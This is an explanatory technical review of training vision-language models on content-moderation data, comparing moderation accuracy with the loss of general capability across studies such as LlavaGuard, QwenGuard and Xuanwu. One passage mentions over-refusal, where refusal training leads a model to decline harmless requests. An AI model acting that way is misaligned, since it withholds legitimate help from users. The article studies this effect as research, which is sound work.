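# Training vision-language models on content-moderation data: moderation accuracy and general capability

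## Moderation data and how a vision-language model learns from it

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, image or video breaks the rules of the platform that carries it. Human moderators are slow and expensive, so platforms use software for much of the work, including, in recent years, vision-language models (VLMs). A VLM combines a language model with an image encoder so that it can answer in text about both images and text. As released, such a model can describe a photograph or read the total off a receipt, but it tends to moderate poorly. Developers therefore train it further on moderation data, which consists of images, texts or both, each labelled with whether and how it breaks a content policy. This training changes the weights that the model's existing abilities depend on. Researchers disagree about how it affects general capability, meaning performance on tasks unrelated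 to moderation.

### The parts of a VLM

Most VLMs in the moderation literature have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A projector, a much smaller network, converts those vectors into the kind that the language model uses for tokens (words or fragments of words). The language model then reads the image and text as one sequence and writes its answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the open model LLaVA, whose projector is a single matrix $W$. It computes $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ the converted ones. Qwen2.5-VL, the starting point for several moderation experiments, uses a two-layer network as its projector. Its converted image vectors then enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

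The parts differ greatly in size. Xuanwu VL-2B, a moderation model from the Chinese company Hello Group, has 304 million parameters in its encoder, 4 million in its projector and 1.7 billion in its language model (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Xuanwu*, 2026). So about 85% of the weights that moderation training can alter are in the part that also handles language and general knowledge. The parts are somewhat less distinct in newer models. Qwen3.5 still has a vision encoder, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), its developers trained it natively on mixed sequences of text, images and video. The moderation studies mostly use older models assembled from separate parts, and their results may not apply to the newer ones.

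Training consists of showing the model an image $X_v$, a question or instruction $X_q$ and a target answer, and adjusting the weights $\theta$ so that the target becomes more probable, one token at a time. The quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X_v, X_q)$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the target and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3. Liu and colleagues count only the answer tokens, so the model learns to produce answers and not to reproduce questions. When developers apply this loss to a finished model with a new set of given answers, they call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

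Developers also choose which parts of the model to train. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projection matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the matrix together with the language model, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the projector alone first, and then the whole model on about two trillion tokens.

### Why platforms moved from classifiers to VLMs

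The older tool is a classifier with a fixed set of outputs, such as separate scores for nudity and violence. It is fast, takes little compute, and works on explicit material. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok, reports that such models often miss implicit violations such as suggestive imagery or subtle misinformation. Many violations also lie in the combination of a picture and its caption, which is the premise of the Hateful Memes dataset, and a classifier that processes only one of the two cannot detect them.

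Moderation policies also change, and a classifier must be retrained for each new policy because its categories are built in (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*). A VLM can instead read the policy as part of its instructions. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) defines nine categories of unsafe image, each with a list of what an image may contain and a list of what it may not, so that a platform can move items between the lists. The paper's example is cannabis, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others. A VLM can also explain its decisions. *ICM-Assistant* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a requirement, because users and regulators increasingly expect platforms to disclose why they removed something.

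Vision-language models (VLMs) don't moderate images well without further training. On the LlavaGuard test set, the untuned 7-billion-parameter base model caught 29% of the unsafe images. After Helff and colleagues fine-tuned it on fewer than 5,000 examples, it caught 91%. *SafeVision* (2025) reports that large VLMs are too slow and expensive for bulk moderation, and that small ones often do worse than traditional classifiers. Fine-tuning a small VLM is the obvious compromise, which helps explain why most of the evidence on the side effects of this training comes from small models.

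### One meme in five training forms

A hypothetical meme pairs a photograph of a tortoise crossing a road with the caption "Our over-60s, hard at work". The photograph is harmless and the caption alone could be praise, but together they mock older employees, which violates the platform's policy against demeaning people for their age. A developer could include this meme in a training set in any of five forms.

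| Form | Answer the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Bare label | Yes (to the question whether the post breaks the policy) |
| Structured verdict with rationale | Rating: unsafe. Category: humiliation or harassment. Rationale: image and caption together present older workers as slow, and the policy forbids demeaning people for their age. |
| Detailed description | A tortoise crosses an empty road in daylight. White letters above it read "Our over-60s, hard at work". The joke likens older employees to a slow animal. |
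| Reasoned verdict | The picture shows a tortoise and the caption names workers over 60. Tortoises are a byword for slowness, so the pairing mocks these workers for their age, which the policy forbids. Verdict: unsafe, harassment. |
| Refusal | I can't help with writing more jokes like this one. |

Wang and colleagues used bare labels, restricting the answer to yes or no. LlavaGuard produces the structured verdict as a JSON record, which other software can read automatically. Piao and colleagues began with descriptions of about 100,000 images, without verdicts. Xuanwu uses the reasoned verdict, which its developers summarise as "observe first, reason next, conclude finally". Datasets often mix forms. For example, Wu and colleagues generated 75,000 sets of explanations and 246,000 question-answer pairs from 16,000 images.

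Whether the model writes its reasoning before or after its decision matters because each token in the loss formula depends on the tokens before it. In the structured verdict the rating comes first, so the model has to predict it from the image, the policy and the question, then write a rationale for a rating it has already given. In the reasoned verdict the decision comes last, so the model can also draw on everything it has just written.

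Answer length matters as well. If a training set has equal numbers of one-token moderation labels and 100-token answers to general questions, moderation makes up half of the examples but only about 1% of the answer tokens. The mixture proportion (the share of moderation data in the training set) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit. The effect of answer length also depends on how the loss weights long and short answers. The Qwen3-VL team replaced a per-example loss with one based on the square root of token counts to balance text against multimodal data.

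### Moderation data and refusal data

Refusal data differs from the other four forms because it teaches a model to decline harmful requests, whereas moderation data teaches it to judge content that someone else has posted. Researchers call both "safety data", which can cause confusion because the two often require opposite behaviour. For example, a model might properly decline to write more jokes about older workers, but it has to answer when asked whether the tortoise meme breaks the rules.

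The two kinds of training can even conflict. Piao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL tended to leave out explicit details when it captioned harmful images, because of its built-in safety training. They had Gemma 27B, a more permissive model, add the missing details, then trained Qwen2.5-VL on the resulting captions.

Studies of refusal training are therefore only indirect evidence about the effects of moderation data. *SafeCap* (2026), for example, rewards a model for writing a caption that brings out the safety-relevant parts of an image before it responds. This raised average safety scores by 3.7 to 19.0 points across four model settings, while scores on six tests of ordinary visual ability stayed level or improved. The result shows that safety training need not damage a VLM, but not what training on tens of thousands of verdicts on other people's posts would do. The typical side effects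 also differ. Refusal training risks over-refusal (declining harmless requests), while a model trained on verdicts may start to issue them when nobody has asked.

### How researchers score moderation

Recall is the share of violating posts that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of allowed posts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the policy, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

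Suppose that 50 posts in 1,000 break the rules. A model flags 48 of them, for a recall of 96%, but it also flags 190 of the 950 allowed posts, for a false positive rate of 20%. Its precision is also about 20%, meaning that about four out of five flagged posts are allowed, and its F1 is only 0.33. With a higher threshold for flagging, the model catches 40 violations and wrongly flags 19 posts. Recall falls to 80%, but the false positive rate drops to 2% and F1 rises to 0.73. Most platforms would surely prefer the second setting, but a table that reported only recall would rank it lower.

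This problem occurs in practice. Helff and colleagues measured a recall of 83% for ImageGuard, an earlier moderation model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on unsafe and safe images, was 71%, so it also flagged about 41% of the safe images. Zhang and colleagues report Xuanwu's moderation results as recall on a separate yes-or-no question for each category, a measure on which a model that always answered yes would score 100%. Their ablation on adversarial images does give a false positive rate, 0.08%, and a recall score is hard to interpret without one.

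Setting a threshold requires a numerical score, not just a one-word answer. Wang and colleagues get one by converting the model's raw scores for the tokens "yes" and "no", $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$, into a probability, $p_Y = e^{\ell_Y}/(e^{\ell_Y}+e^{\ell_N})$. AUC, the area under a curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. The usual version, ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen violating post scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed one, so guessing gives 50%. In the TikTok evaluation, a conventional multimodal classifier reached an AUC of 65.3%, untuned LLaVA 58.6% and the best fine-tuned version 87.7%.

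### Tests of general capability

To find out what moderation training costs, researchers run the model before and after on public benchmarks. Ten of them recur.

| Test | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| MMMU | College-level questions in 30 subjects, with charts, diagrams and other images |
| MMStar | Multiple-choice questions selected because they require the image |
| MMT-Bench | A broad sweep of visual tasks, from recognition to navigation |
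| BLINK | Basic perception, such as which of two points is nearer |
| RealWorldQA | Spatial questions about everyday scenes |
| SEED-Bench | Multiple-choice comprehension of images and video |
| GQA | Multi-step questions about objects in photographs and how they relate |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images |
| MathVista | Mathematics from figures and plots |
| IFEval | Text only: instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |

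A steady MMMU score is weak evidence that a model has kept its visual ability, because many of the questions can be answered without the images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the questions from widely used benchmarks without the images, and the models still got 51.2% right on MMMU. They also found that 12 current models averaged above 90% on almost half of the 23,250 items examined, and such easy items can hide a small loss. This matters less for the models in the moderation studies, whose scores have more room to fall and to rise. Piao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 45 on MMMU, against 80.6 for the largest Qwen3-VL model. Scores can also drop because of format failures, in which a model writes the right answer but gets no credit because the scoring software looks for it in a different form.

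### Forgetting and the choice of training method

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new data makes a model lose earlier abilities. The loss formula sums only over the answers in the new training set, so if all of those are moderation verdicts, nothing in it penalises the model for getting worse at geometry. Wu and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 on moderation data alone, as an extra stage after its ordinary training, and its score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers about images, fell from 54.8 to 32.0. When they instead mixed the same moderation data into the ordinary instruction data, the model scored 56.0. Moderation accuracy was nearly the same either way, at 98.7% and 98.6%. Mixing in general data to limit forgetting is known as replay.

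Developers can also limit the change by restricting which weights are trained. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the parts that the developer unfreezes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) applied LoRA to the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, and still merged in 665,000 ordinary examples to preserve general ability. This precaution makes sense because, although a developer can remove the added matrices to recover the original model, they affect every input while they are in place, including those unrelated to moderation.

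Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the source of the answers. The model writes its own, and a rule or another model rewards the good ones. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the variant that most of the moderation studies use, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training raises the probability of those that beat the group's average reward and lowers that of the rest:

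$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. If six of eight verdicts are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that image. SFT, by contrast, pulls the model towards the exact wording of the given answer even when the model's verdict was already correct. Piao and colleagues expect RL to preserve more of a model's knowledge because it trains on answers that the model already tends to produce. Many developers, including Zhang and colleagues, use SFT and RL in sequence.

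There are three competing views of moderation training. Piao and colleagues argue that SFT on moderation labels fits a model to one policy and one style of answer, so it loses the ability to follow other instructions. Zhang and colleagues hold that one model can learn to moderate and keep its general capability, given enough general data and careful curation. The third view is that moderation should be done separately from the general model's answers, by either a guard model trained only to judge content or a small added classifier. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes one such classifier, which the research institute ETRI attached to Qwen2.5-VL.

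## The view that moderation labels narrow a model

The case that moderation labels damage a general model rests mostly on one comparison. Piao and colleagues tested QwenGuard-7B against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model they treat as its starting point. The LlavaGuard team had produced QwenGuard-7B, a guard model, by SFT on its own labels.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | QwenGuard-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
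| LlavaGuard's own test (moderation) | 57.08 | 84.57 | +27.49 |
| UnsafeBench (moderation) | 41.71 | 43.56 | +1.85 |
| SafeEditBench (moderation) | 48.68 | 32.76 | −15.92 |
| MMMU | 45.00 | 36.00 | −9.00 |
| RealWorldQA | 68.50 | 57.00 | −11.50 |
| BLINK | 54.66 | 12.05 | −42.61 |
| MMT-Bench | 59.55 | 38.89 | −20.66 |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.92 | 35.98 | −20.94 |

QwenGuard gained 27 points on the test that came with its training data but did worse on all four general tests. BLINK accounts for about half of the drop in the general average. Its questions are multiple-choice with at most four options, so a model that picked letters at random would score at least 25%. QwenGuard's score of 12% suggests that it often gave no letter, which would be a format failure and not necessarily a loss of perception. Without BLINK, the average drop is still 13.7 points, although format failures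 may have lowered the other scores too.

The narrowing also shows up within moderation. UnsafeBench contains real and AI-generated images in nine categories of harm, and Piao and colleagues had the models judge them by OpenAI's content policy. QwenGuard beat the general model on shocking images (74 against 47) and sexual ones (51 against 36), but did worse on spam (4 against 23), political content (12 against 23) and deception (23 against 34). LlavaGuard's nine categories have no counterpart to those last three, so QwenGuard seems to have improved on some of the harms it was trained on and become worse at detecting others. Violence doesn't fit this pattern, because LlavaGuard covers it and the score still fell from 69 to 50.

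### SafeEditBench and the policy experiment

Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench to test whether a model judges an image by the policy in its prompt or by one it learnt in training. They took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used Google's image editor to change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Each edited image keeps the original's scene and composition, so a model can't tell the two apart by general appearance.

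Human annotators then labelled every image under five policies written by Google's Gemini model. L1, the most permissive, forbids a few things, such as credible threats and impersonation for fraud. L3 resembles an ordinary platform's rules. L5 belongs to an imaginary theocracy and forbids kissing, nude statues and images of protest against its leader. The share of images labelled unsafe rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5.

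In the policy experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B under one policy and tested it under all five. The scores below are F1, except under L1, where no image is unsafe and they use accuracy instead. The last column is the simple mean of the other five.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 49.3 |
| SFT on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
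| SFT on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 | 50.1 |
| SFT on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 | 51.6 |

The most striking result in the paper is that the model called every image safe after SFT on L1. A model that never flags anything has an F1 of 0, however many safe images it classifies correctly. Under L5, this model would still have classified about 41% of the images correctly. If every training label under L1 was "safe", as in the test set, then always answering "safe" was a perfect solution to the training task. The experiment shows only that SFT will teach a model to disregard the policy when training does not penalize doing so. RL under L1 did not cause this collapse, but it taught the model little, since accuracy on L1 rose only from 47.5 to 50.

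The other two rows support the argument much less. SFT on L4 lowered the model's score under L5 by 12 points, which is a sign of overfitting. But the mean over the five policies rose slightly after SFT on L4 and after SFT on L5. Piao and colleagues describe the L5-trained model's drops under L1 and L2 as severe, but they were 6.8 points under L1 and 1.4 under L2.

Differences of that size mean little on a test this small. The paper lists 128 images in one place and 62 pairs, or 124 images, in another. The published L1 accuracies are all multiples of 1/118, so the researchers probably scored 118. If so, the 6.8-point drop under L1 is a difference of eight images, and the standard error of a single accuracy near 50% is about 4.6 points. The collapse after SFT on L1 is far too large to be noise, but most of the other differences in the table could be.

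### How a template can displace the question

Piao and colleagues trace the losses to the fact that SFT fits the joint distribution of questions and answers in the training data. The loss formula shows how this could tie a model to one template. In LlavaGuard's data, the question $X_q$ is always a long policy followed by a request for the JSON record. Call this nearly constant prompt $q_0$. For an image $X_v$ and an answer $y$, the training then measures only

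$$P_\theta(y \mid X_v, q_0)$$

A model that answers the question it is given and a model that writes a safety record for any image, whatever the question, have the same loss if they write the same records when given $q_0$. The data therefore does not favour the first model, and training may reach the second more easily.

The fixed opening of the answers makes the problem worse. Every answer begins with the same bracket and field name, and Helff and colleagues trained their LlavaGuard models for three passes over 4,571 examples, so each model was trained on that opening about 13,700 times. If a model starts its reply to a question about traffic with this opening, it will probably complete the safety record.

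An example in the paper fits this account well. Piao and colleagues showed QwenGuard a street scene, asked how many cars were approaching, and told it to reply with only the letter of the correct option. Instead, it wrote a paragraph saying that the image showed a residential area and broke no safety rules. The paragraph also gave the wrong answer, saying that no cars were approaching when the correct answer was one.

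In another example, the policy in the prompt explicitly allowed historical displays of guns, but QwenGuard rated a revolver in a museum-like setting unsafe and cited a rule against encouraging the use of weapons. The prompt had no such rule, but LlavaGuard's policy has a category for weapons. These two cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often either error occurs.

It is only partly true that QwenGuard learnt a single policy. Of the 5,466 examples in LlavaGuard's full dataset, 3,242 use the default policy and the rest use altered versions. In some of the altered examples, Helff and colleagues declared the violated category permissible and changed the rating from unsafe to safe. In others, they exempted up to three categories unrelated to the violation, so the rating stayed the same. Their published scores imply that LlavaGuard-7B correctly judged about 89% of the examples whose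 rating had changed to safe, so SFT on verdicts can teach a model to take the policy into account.

But the variation was narrow. The nine categories and the JSON record stayed the same, and the team appended one stock statement to the rationale for each exception, explaining that the policy permits this category and that the image is therefore safe. A model could learn to recognise a stated exemption without learning to apply an unfamiliar rule.

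Later work suggests that training on more varied policies helps a good deal. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests models on image moderation under changing policies. QwenGuard-7B averaged 47.2% accuracy, below the 52.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although its F1 was higher (39.2 against 20.6). The paper's own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, reached 78.1%, with 69.9% on the branch of the test with shifted policies and 86.3% on the other. According to its model card, it was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by SFT with randomised policies, followed by a stage called boundary-pair policy adaptation. It is unclear how much of the gain came from each stage. Still, training that began with SFT on verdicts produced a model that follows new policies far better than its base model, which counts against the idea that such SFT must make a model rigid.

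None of this shows whether the model can still read a chart. PolicyShiftGuard-7B also writes its answers in a fixed form: "true" or "false", followed by a short reason. Randomising the policy encourages a model to read the policy, but gives it no practice in recognising prompts that contain no policy and ask for something else.

### Forgetting in other multimodal models

Large losses after narrow training also occur outside moderation. Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, fine-tuned LLaVA and NVILA, another family of VLMs, on tasks such as captioning and image classification, then measured how well the models retained their earlier abilities. Forgetting became severe as training extended past the language model's last few layers into earlier ones. They attribute the forgetting to small, narrowly focused training sets, a description that fits LlavaGuard's 4,571 examples.

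Their analysis helps to explain why training on one task can disturb another. If training changes a single weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\Delta W_{ij}$, the model's output $f$ shifts by approximately

$$\|\Delta f\|_2 \approx \|J_i\|_2 \cdot |\Delta W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|$$

where $h_j$ is the signal that arrives at the weight and $J_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to the unit that the weight feeds. Suppose that moderation training changes two weights by 0.001 each, and that the sensitivity is 5 for both. On a geometry question, the signal arriving at one weight is 10 and at the other 0.01. The first change shifts the answer by 0.05 and the second by 0.00005. Equal changes can therefore do very unequal damage, and ordinary SFT takes no account of the difference.

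Hwang and colleagues use this result to protect the more important weights. They score each weight by the same product, with its current size $|W_{ij}|$ in place of the change, then freeze the high-scoring weights and train the rest. They estimate the scores using prompts that the model generated from random tokens, so they don't need the original training data. The method preserved old abilities better than earlier methods did on both model families.

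A repair after training is also possible. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, blend the original and fine-tuned models one weight at a time. Each weight moves back from its fine-tuned value towards its original value by a fraction

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha\, c_{\text{old}}}{\alpha\, c_{\text{old}} + c_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ are curvatures, which measure how sharply the loss on the old tasks and on the new task rises as the weight moves away from its best value. The developer chooses the constant $\alpha$ according to how much the old tasks matter. With $\alpha = 1$, a weight with a curvature of 9 for the old tasks and 1 for the new one moves 90% of the way back to its original value. If the curvatures are swapped, it moves only 10% of the way back. In experiments on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, this method balanced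 old and new abilities better than earlier merging methods did.

These papers make the fall in QwenGuard's scores more believable, because they find the same kind of loss after quite different training. They also weaken the case that learning to moderate must cause this loss. If a developer can restore or protect many of the weights that matter for general tasks and keep most of the new skill, then the loss comes from unrestricted training on narrow data. However, neither team reports trying its method on moderation verdicts. Verdicts may be a harder case than captions, because they repeat a few ratings and categories in one format, while captions differ from one image to the next.

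### QwenGuard's base model and training

The comparison shows losses only if QwenGuard-7B was made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The LlavaGuard paper doesn't establish this, because the models it presents start from LLaVA-OneVision. The best evidence is the Hugging Face listing for a smaller version, QwenGuard-v1.2-3B, where the LlavaGuard group's account, AIML-TUDA, gives Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct as the base and LlavaGuard's dataset as the training data. It is therefore very likely, though not confirmed, that the 7-billion-parameter version has the corresponding base.

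Comparing QwenGuard with a different base model would change some results more than others. Piao and colleagues also tested the older Qwen2-VL-7B on SafeEditBench, where it scored 36.65. Measured against that model, QwenGuard's loss would shrink from 16 points to 4. But a mismatched baseline couldn't explain QwenGuard's collapse to below chance on BLINK, because no competent general model scores that low on it.

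The training method is less certain. Helff and colleagues' code repository lists LLaMA-Factory as the software used to train QwenGuard, but LLaMA-Factory supports both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so it's unclear how many of the weights changed. They trained the LlavaGuard models with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ in less than four hours on five GPUs, but QwenGuard's settings may have differed. Training on the same labels in a way that changed the weights less might have done less damage.

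The comparison is also limited evidence about SFT in general, because Piao and colleagues evaluated a finished model from another laboratory and did not run SFT on LlavaGuard's verdicts themselves. Their own RL run on the same data kept the general average at 57.02, so the images and ratings alone probably did not cause the loss. But besides the choice between SFT and RL, the two models come from different teams with different settings, and the SFT model also had to learn to reproduce thousands of synthetic rationales. A matched pair of runs from the same starting point would separate these causes.

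### How far one guard model can stand for the rest

Piao and colleagues refer to guard models that lose their basic ability to follow instructions, but their table of general benchmarks includes only one guard model, QwenGuard-7B. They tested more guard models on SafeEditBench, where QwenGuard looks unusual even compared with a close relative. It scored 32.76 overall, while LlavaGuard-7B, which has a different base model but training data from the same project, scored 44.16.

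The results under L1 support the same conclusion. Half of the images are edited versions with the violation removed, so a model that kept applying LlavaGuard's policy should call about half of the images safe and score about 50% under L1, where "safe" is always correct. LlavaGuard-7B scored 49%, as expected of a working moderator that doesn't adapt to a new policy. QwenGuard-7B scored 16%, which is too low to be explained by applying the old policy, so it must have been flagging harmless images or failing to give a readable verdict.

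Even more strangely, QwenGuard-3B scored 0 under both L1, where every image is safe, and L5, where most are unsafe. A model that flagged every image would have scored about 74 under L5. Most likely, QwenGuard-3B rarely produced a verdict in the format the researchers' prompt required. If so, the QwenGuard models may be unusually brittle for models trained this way, and their scores would be a poor guide to what a typical guard model loses.

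The LlavaGuard team was building a guard model, which doesn't need to count cars, and its dataset contains no ordinary questions that would preserve that skill. QwenGuard therefore indicates what can happen when a developer trains on verdicts without precautions, but it isn't evidence about a mixture in which verdicts are a tenth of the examples. Even without precautions, the damage varies, and VLMs fine-tuned to detect hateful memes have shown smaller losses.

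Wu and colleagues provide the best independent support for the narrowing view. They found that LLaVA-1.5 did much worse on open-ended questions after a stage of training on moderation data alone. The same team trained the model, knew its base and measured it before and after. The test asked for free-form answers, so a missing option letter can't explain the drop. But the drop did not occur when the team mixed in ordinary instruction data, which suggests that moderation labels harm general capability mainly when a model trains on nothing else.

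## The view that one model can learn both

If moderation labels harm a model mainly when it trains on nothing else, adding ordinary data should prevent most of the damage. The fullest published account of an attempt describes Xuanwu VL-2B, which Hello Group released in March 2026. Zhang and colleagues wanted one small model that could moderate posts, read text that spammers had disguised, and still answer general questions. They trained it on about 31 million examples, about one million of them moderation data, and published its scores at three points during training.

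### The mixture at each step

Xuanwu joins an image encoder called InternViT-300M to the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Its training had five steps.

| Step | General | Moderation | Adversarial | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector alignment | 1.3M | none | none | $10^{-3}$ |
| General pre-training | 17.33M | none | none | $10^{-3}$ |
| Mid-training | 1.898M (68%) | 646k (23%) | 257k (9%) | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
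| SFT | 8.01M (95%) | 359k (4%) | 39k (0.5%) | $10^{-5}$ |
| RL | none | none | 810k (100%) | $10^{-6}$ |

The adversarial examples train the model to find contact details and banned text that spammers have hidden in images. One spammer, for instance, spelt out a chat group's number in mahjong tiles.

Mid-training added the first large block of moderation data. It contained 418,000 images and 180,000 texts, some violating and some allowed, plus 48,000 captions and transcriptions. Mid-training also used 1.75 million general examples replayed from pre-training, a 10% sample of that data, and another 148,000 that taught the model to follow detailed instructions. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times lower than in pre-training, and this alone would limit forgetting.

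The percentages understate how much of mid-training went to moderation. Zhang and colleagues oversampled their business data (the moderation and adversarial examples), but they don't say by how much. If they drew each business example twice as often as a general one, the business share would have been 49%, not 32%. They also don't report what share of the answer tokens came from business data.

The general data in SFT consisted of 5.14 million multimodal examples and 2.87 million text-only ones. The RL step used GRPO and no general data. Its main safeguard against forgetting was a small penalty on answers that the model would have been unlikely to give before RL.

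### Why general data should limit the damage

The loss formula shows how a mixture can protect a model. Let $p$ be the weight of the business data in the total loss:

$$L(\theta) = p\,L_{\text{business}}(\theta) + (1-p)\,L_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

Suppose that a small change to the weights lowers the business loss by $a$ and raises the general loss by $b$. The change lowers the total only if $pa > (1-p)b$, which means that

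$$\frac{b}{a} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $p$ equals the business share of the examples, this limit is 0.48 in mid-training and 0.05 in SFT. So SFT favours a change that improves moderation only if it harms general answers by less than a twentieth of the moderation gain. For a guard model trained only on verdicts, $p$ is 1, so there is no limit.

The mixture also makes clear that the model should give a verdict only when asked, which is ambiguous if every training prompt asks for one. A model that answered every question with a safety record would do badly on the 1.9 million general examples in mid-training, so the loss would push it to base its response on the question.

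### Filtering and clustering

General data can only protect the abilities it exercises, so the choice of examples matters as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a judge to remove noisy or contradictory examples. They also used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to remove badly matched pairs. They deleted near-duplicates by comparing compact fingerprints of the images and texts. In at least one case, they also compared new data with their evaluation sets to keep test items out of training.

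Next came clustering. The team turned each example into a vector and grouped the vectors with K-means, an algorithm that places $k$ centres so as to minimise

$$\sum_i \min_j \|x_i - c_j\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for example $i$ and $c_j$ is a centre. They used hundreds of thousands of centres, then thinned out the largest clusters, such as selfies and products on white backgrounds.

Suppose one cluster holds 50,000 selfies and another holds 40 circuit diagrams. A random 10% sample would contain about 5,000 selfies and four diagrams. A cap of 500 examples per cluster would keep 500 selfies and all 40 diagrams, so the model would train on many more diagrams. In mid-training, the team used K-means to balance business data against general data, expecting this to reduce forgetting.

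For SFT, two larger models checked the answers and flagged suspect examples. This filtering cut one set of 840,000 examples to about 70,000. It's unclear how strict the filtering was overall, because the paper reports starting with about 8 million raw examples and training on 8.4 million.

They tested the SFT curation only on adversarial images. Without it, recall fell by 3.5 points and the false positive rate rose from 0.08% to 0.31%. They report no run without the clustering, so its effect on forgetting is unknown.

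### Scores from stage to stage

The multimodal average below covers seven tests, including MMMU, MMStar, OCRBench and MathVista. The text average covers nine tests without images. Adversarial OCR recall is the share of hidden characters that the model read correctly.

| Measure (%) | After pre-training | After mid-training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal average | 62.29 | 62.63 | 67.90 |
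| Text average | 51.96 | 56.14 | 58.38 |
| Moderation recall | 57.11 | 94.44 | 94.38 |
| Adversarial OCR recall | 63.75 | 75.35 | 82.82 |

Mid-training is the most informative step, because at least a third of the training used business data and the same team measured the model before and after. Moderation recall rose by 37 points, and neither general average fell. The model trained on about 140 times as many moderation examples as the LlavaGuard models, without losses comparable to QwenGuard's. A small model can therefore train on a large amount of moderation data without a severe loss of general capability.

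The multimodal average rose by 0.34 points only because MathVista rose by 3.7. The other six tests fell by 0.2 points on average, which is too little to matter. MMMU fell the most, from 44.89 to 44.00, a difference of eight questions out of 900.

Nearly two thirds of the gain in the text average came from IFEval, which rose from 46.69 to 70.50. The moderation data probably contributed little to this rise. The 148,000 instruction examples were included to improve instruction following, which IFEval tests, and some came from a dataset called IFEval-like Data. The other eight text tests rose by 1.7 points on average.

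The result also held when Zhang and colleagues tried two larger image encoders, again scoring the models after mid-training. Moderation recall was 96.18% with one encoder and 95.35% with the other. Both models' multimodal averages were within one point of the main model's, and their text averages were within 1.3 points.

After mid-training, the multimodal average rose another 5.3 points, most likely because of the millions of general examples in SFT. Moderation recall held steady even though moderation data made up only about 4% of that stage. But that was still 359,000 examples, more than half as many as in mid-training. A developer with 100,000 SFT examples who copied the percentage would have only about 4,300 moderation examples and might not get the same result.

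The effects of SFT and RL are hard to separate because the team published no general or moderation scores between the two. One would most expect forgetting during RL, because it used only adversarial data, and the gains from SFT could hide any loss. Two of the 16 general scores fell between mid-training and the finished model. MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by less than a point, but GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, fell from 78.92 to 73.92, even though SFT included that benchmark's training questions.

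### Moderation recall by category

The steady average for moderation also hides some movement between categories.

| Category | Test items | After pre-training | After mid-training | Finished model | InternVL 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 973 | 92.29 | 98.56 | 99.38 | 88.39 |
| High-risk | 845 | 40.95 | 97.51 | 97.99 | 7.93 |
| Illegal | 872 | 29.53 | 98.36 | 92.19 | 12.93 |
| Pornographic | 802 | 82.29 | 98.92 | 97.15 | 61.80 |
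| Vulgar | 907 | 38.23 | 72.31 | 79.08 | 25.72 |
| Other violations | 589 | 17.16 | 95.91 | 94.89 | 47.50 |
| Normal | 893 | 99.35 | 99.52 | 99.95 | 91.60 |

Recall on illegal content fell by 6 points after mid-training, or about 54 more misses on 872 items. Recall on vulgar content rose by 7 points, or about 61 more catches. These changes don't cancel out for a platform, because missing a drug sale is usually worse than missing a crude joke. The overall moderation score can therefore stay steady while the model gets worse at an important part of the task.

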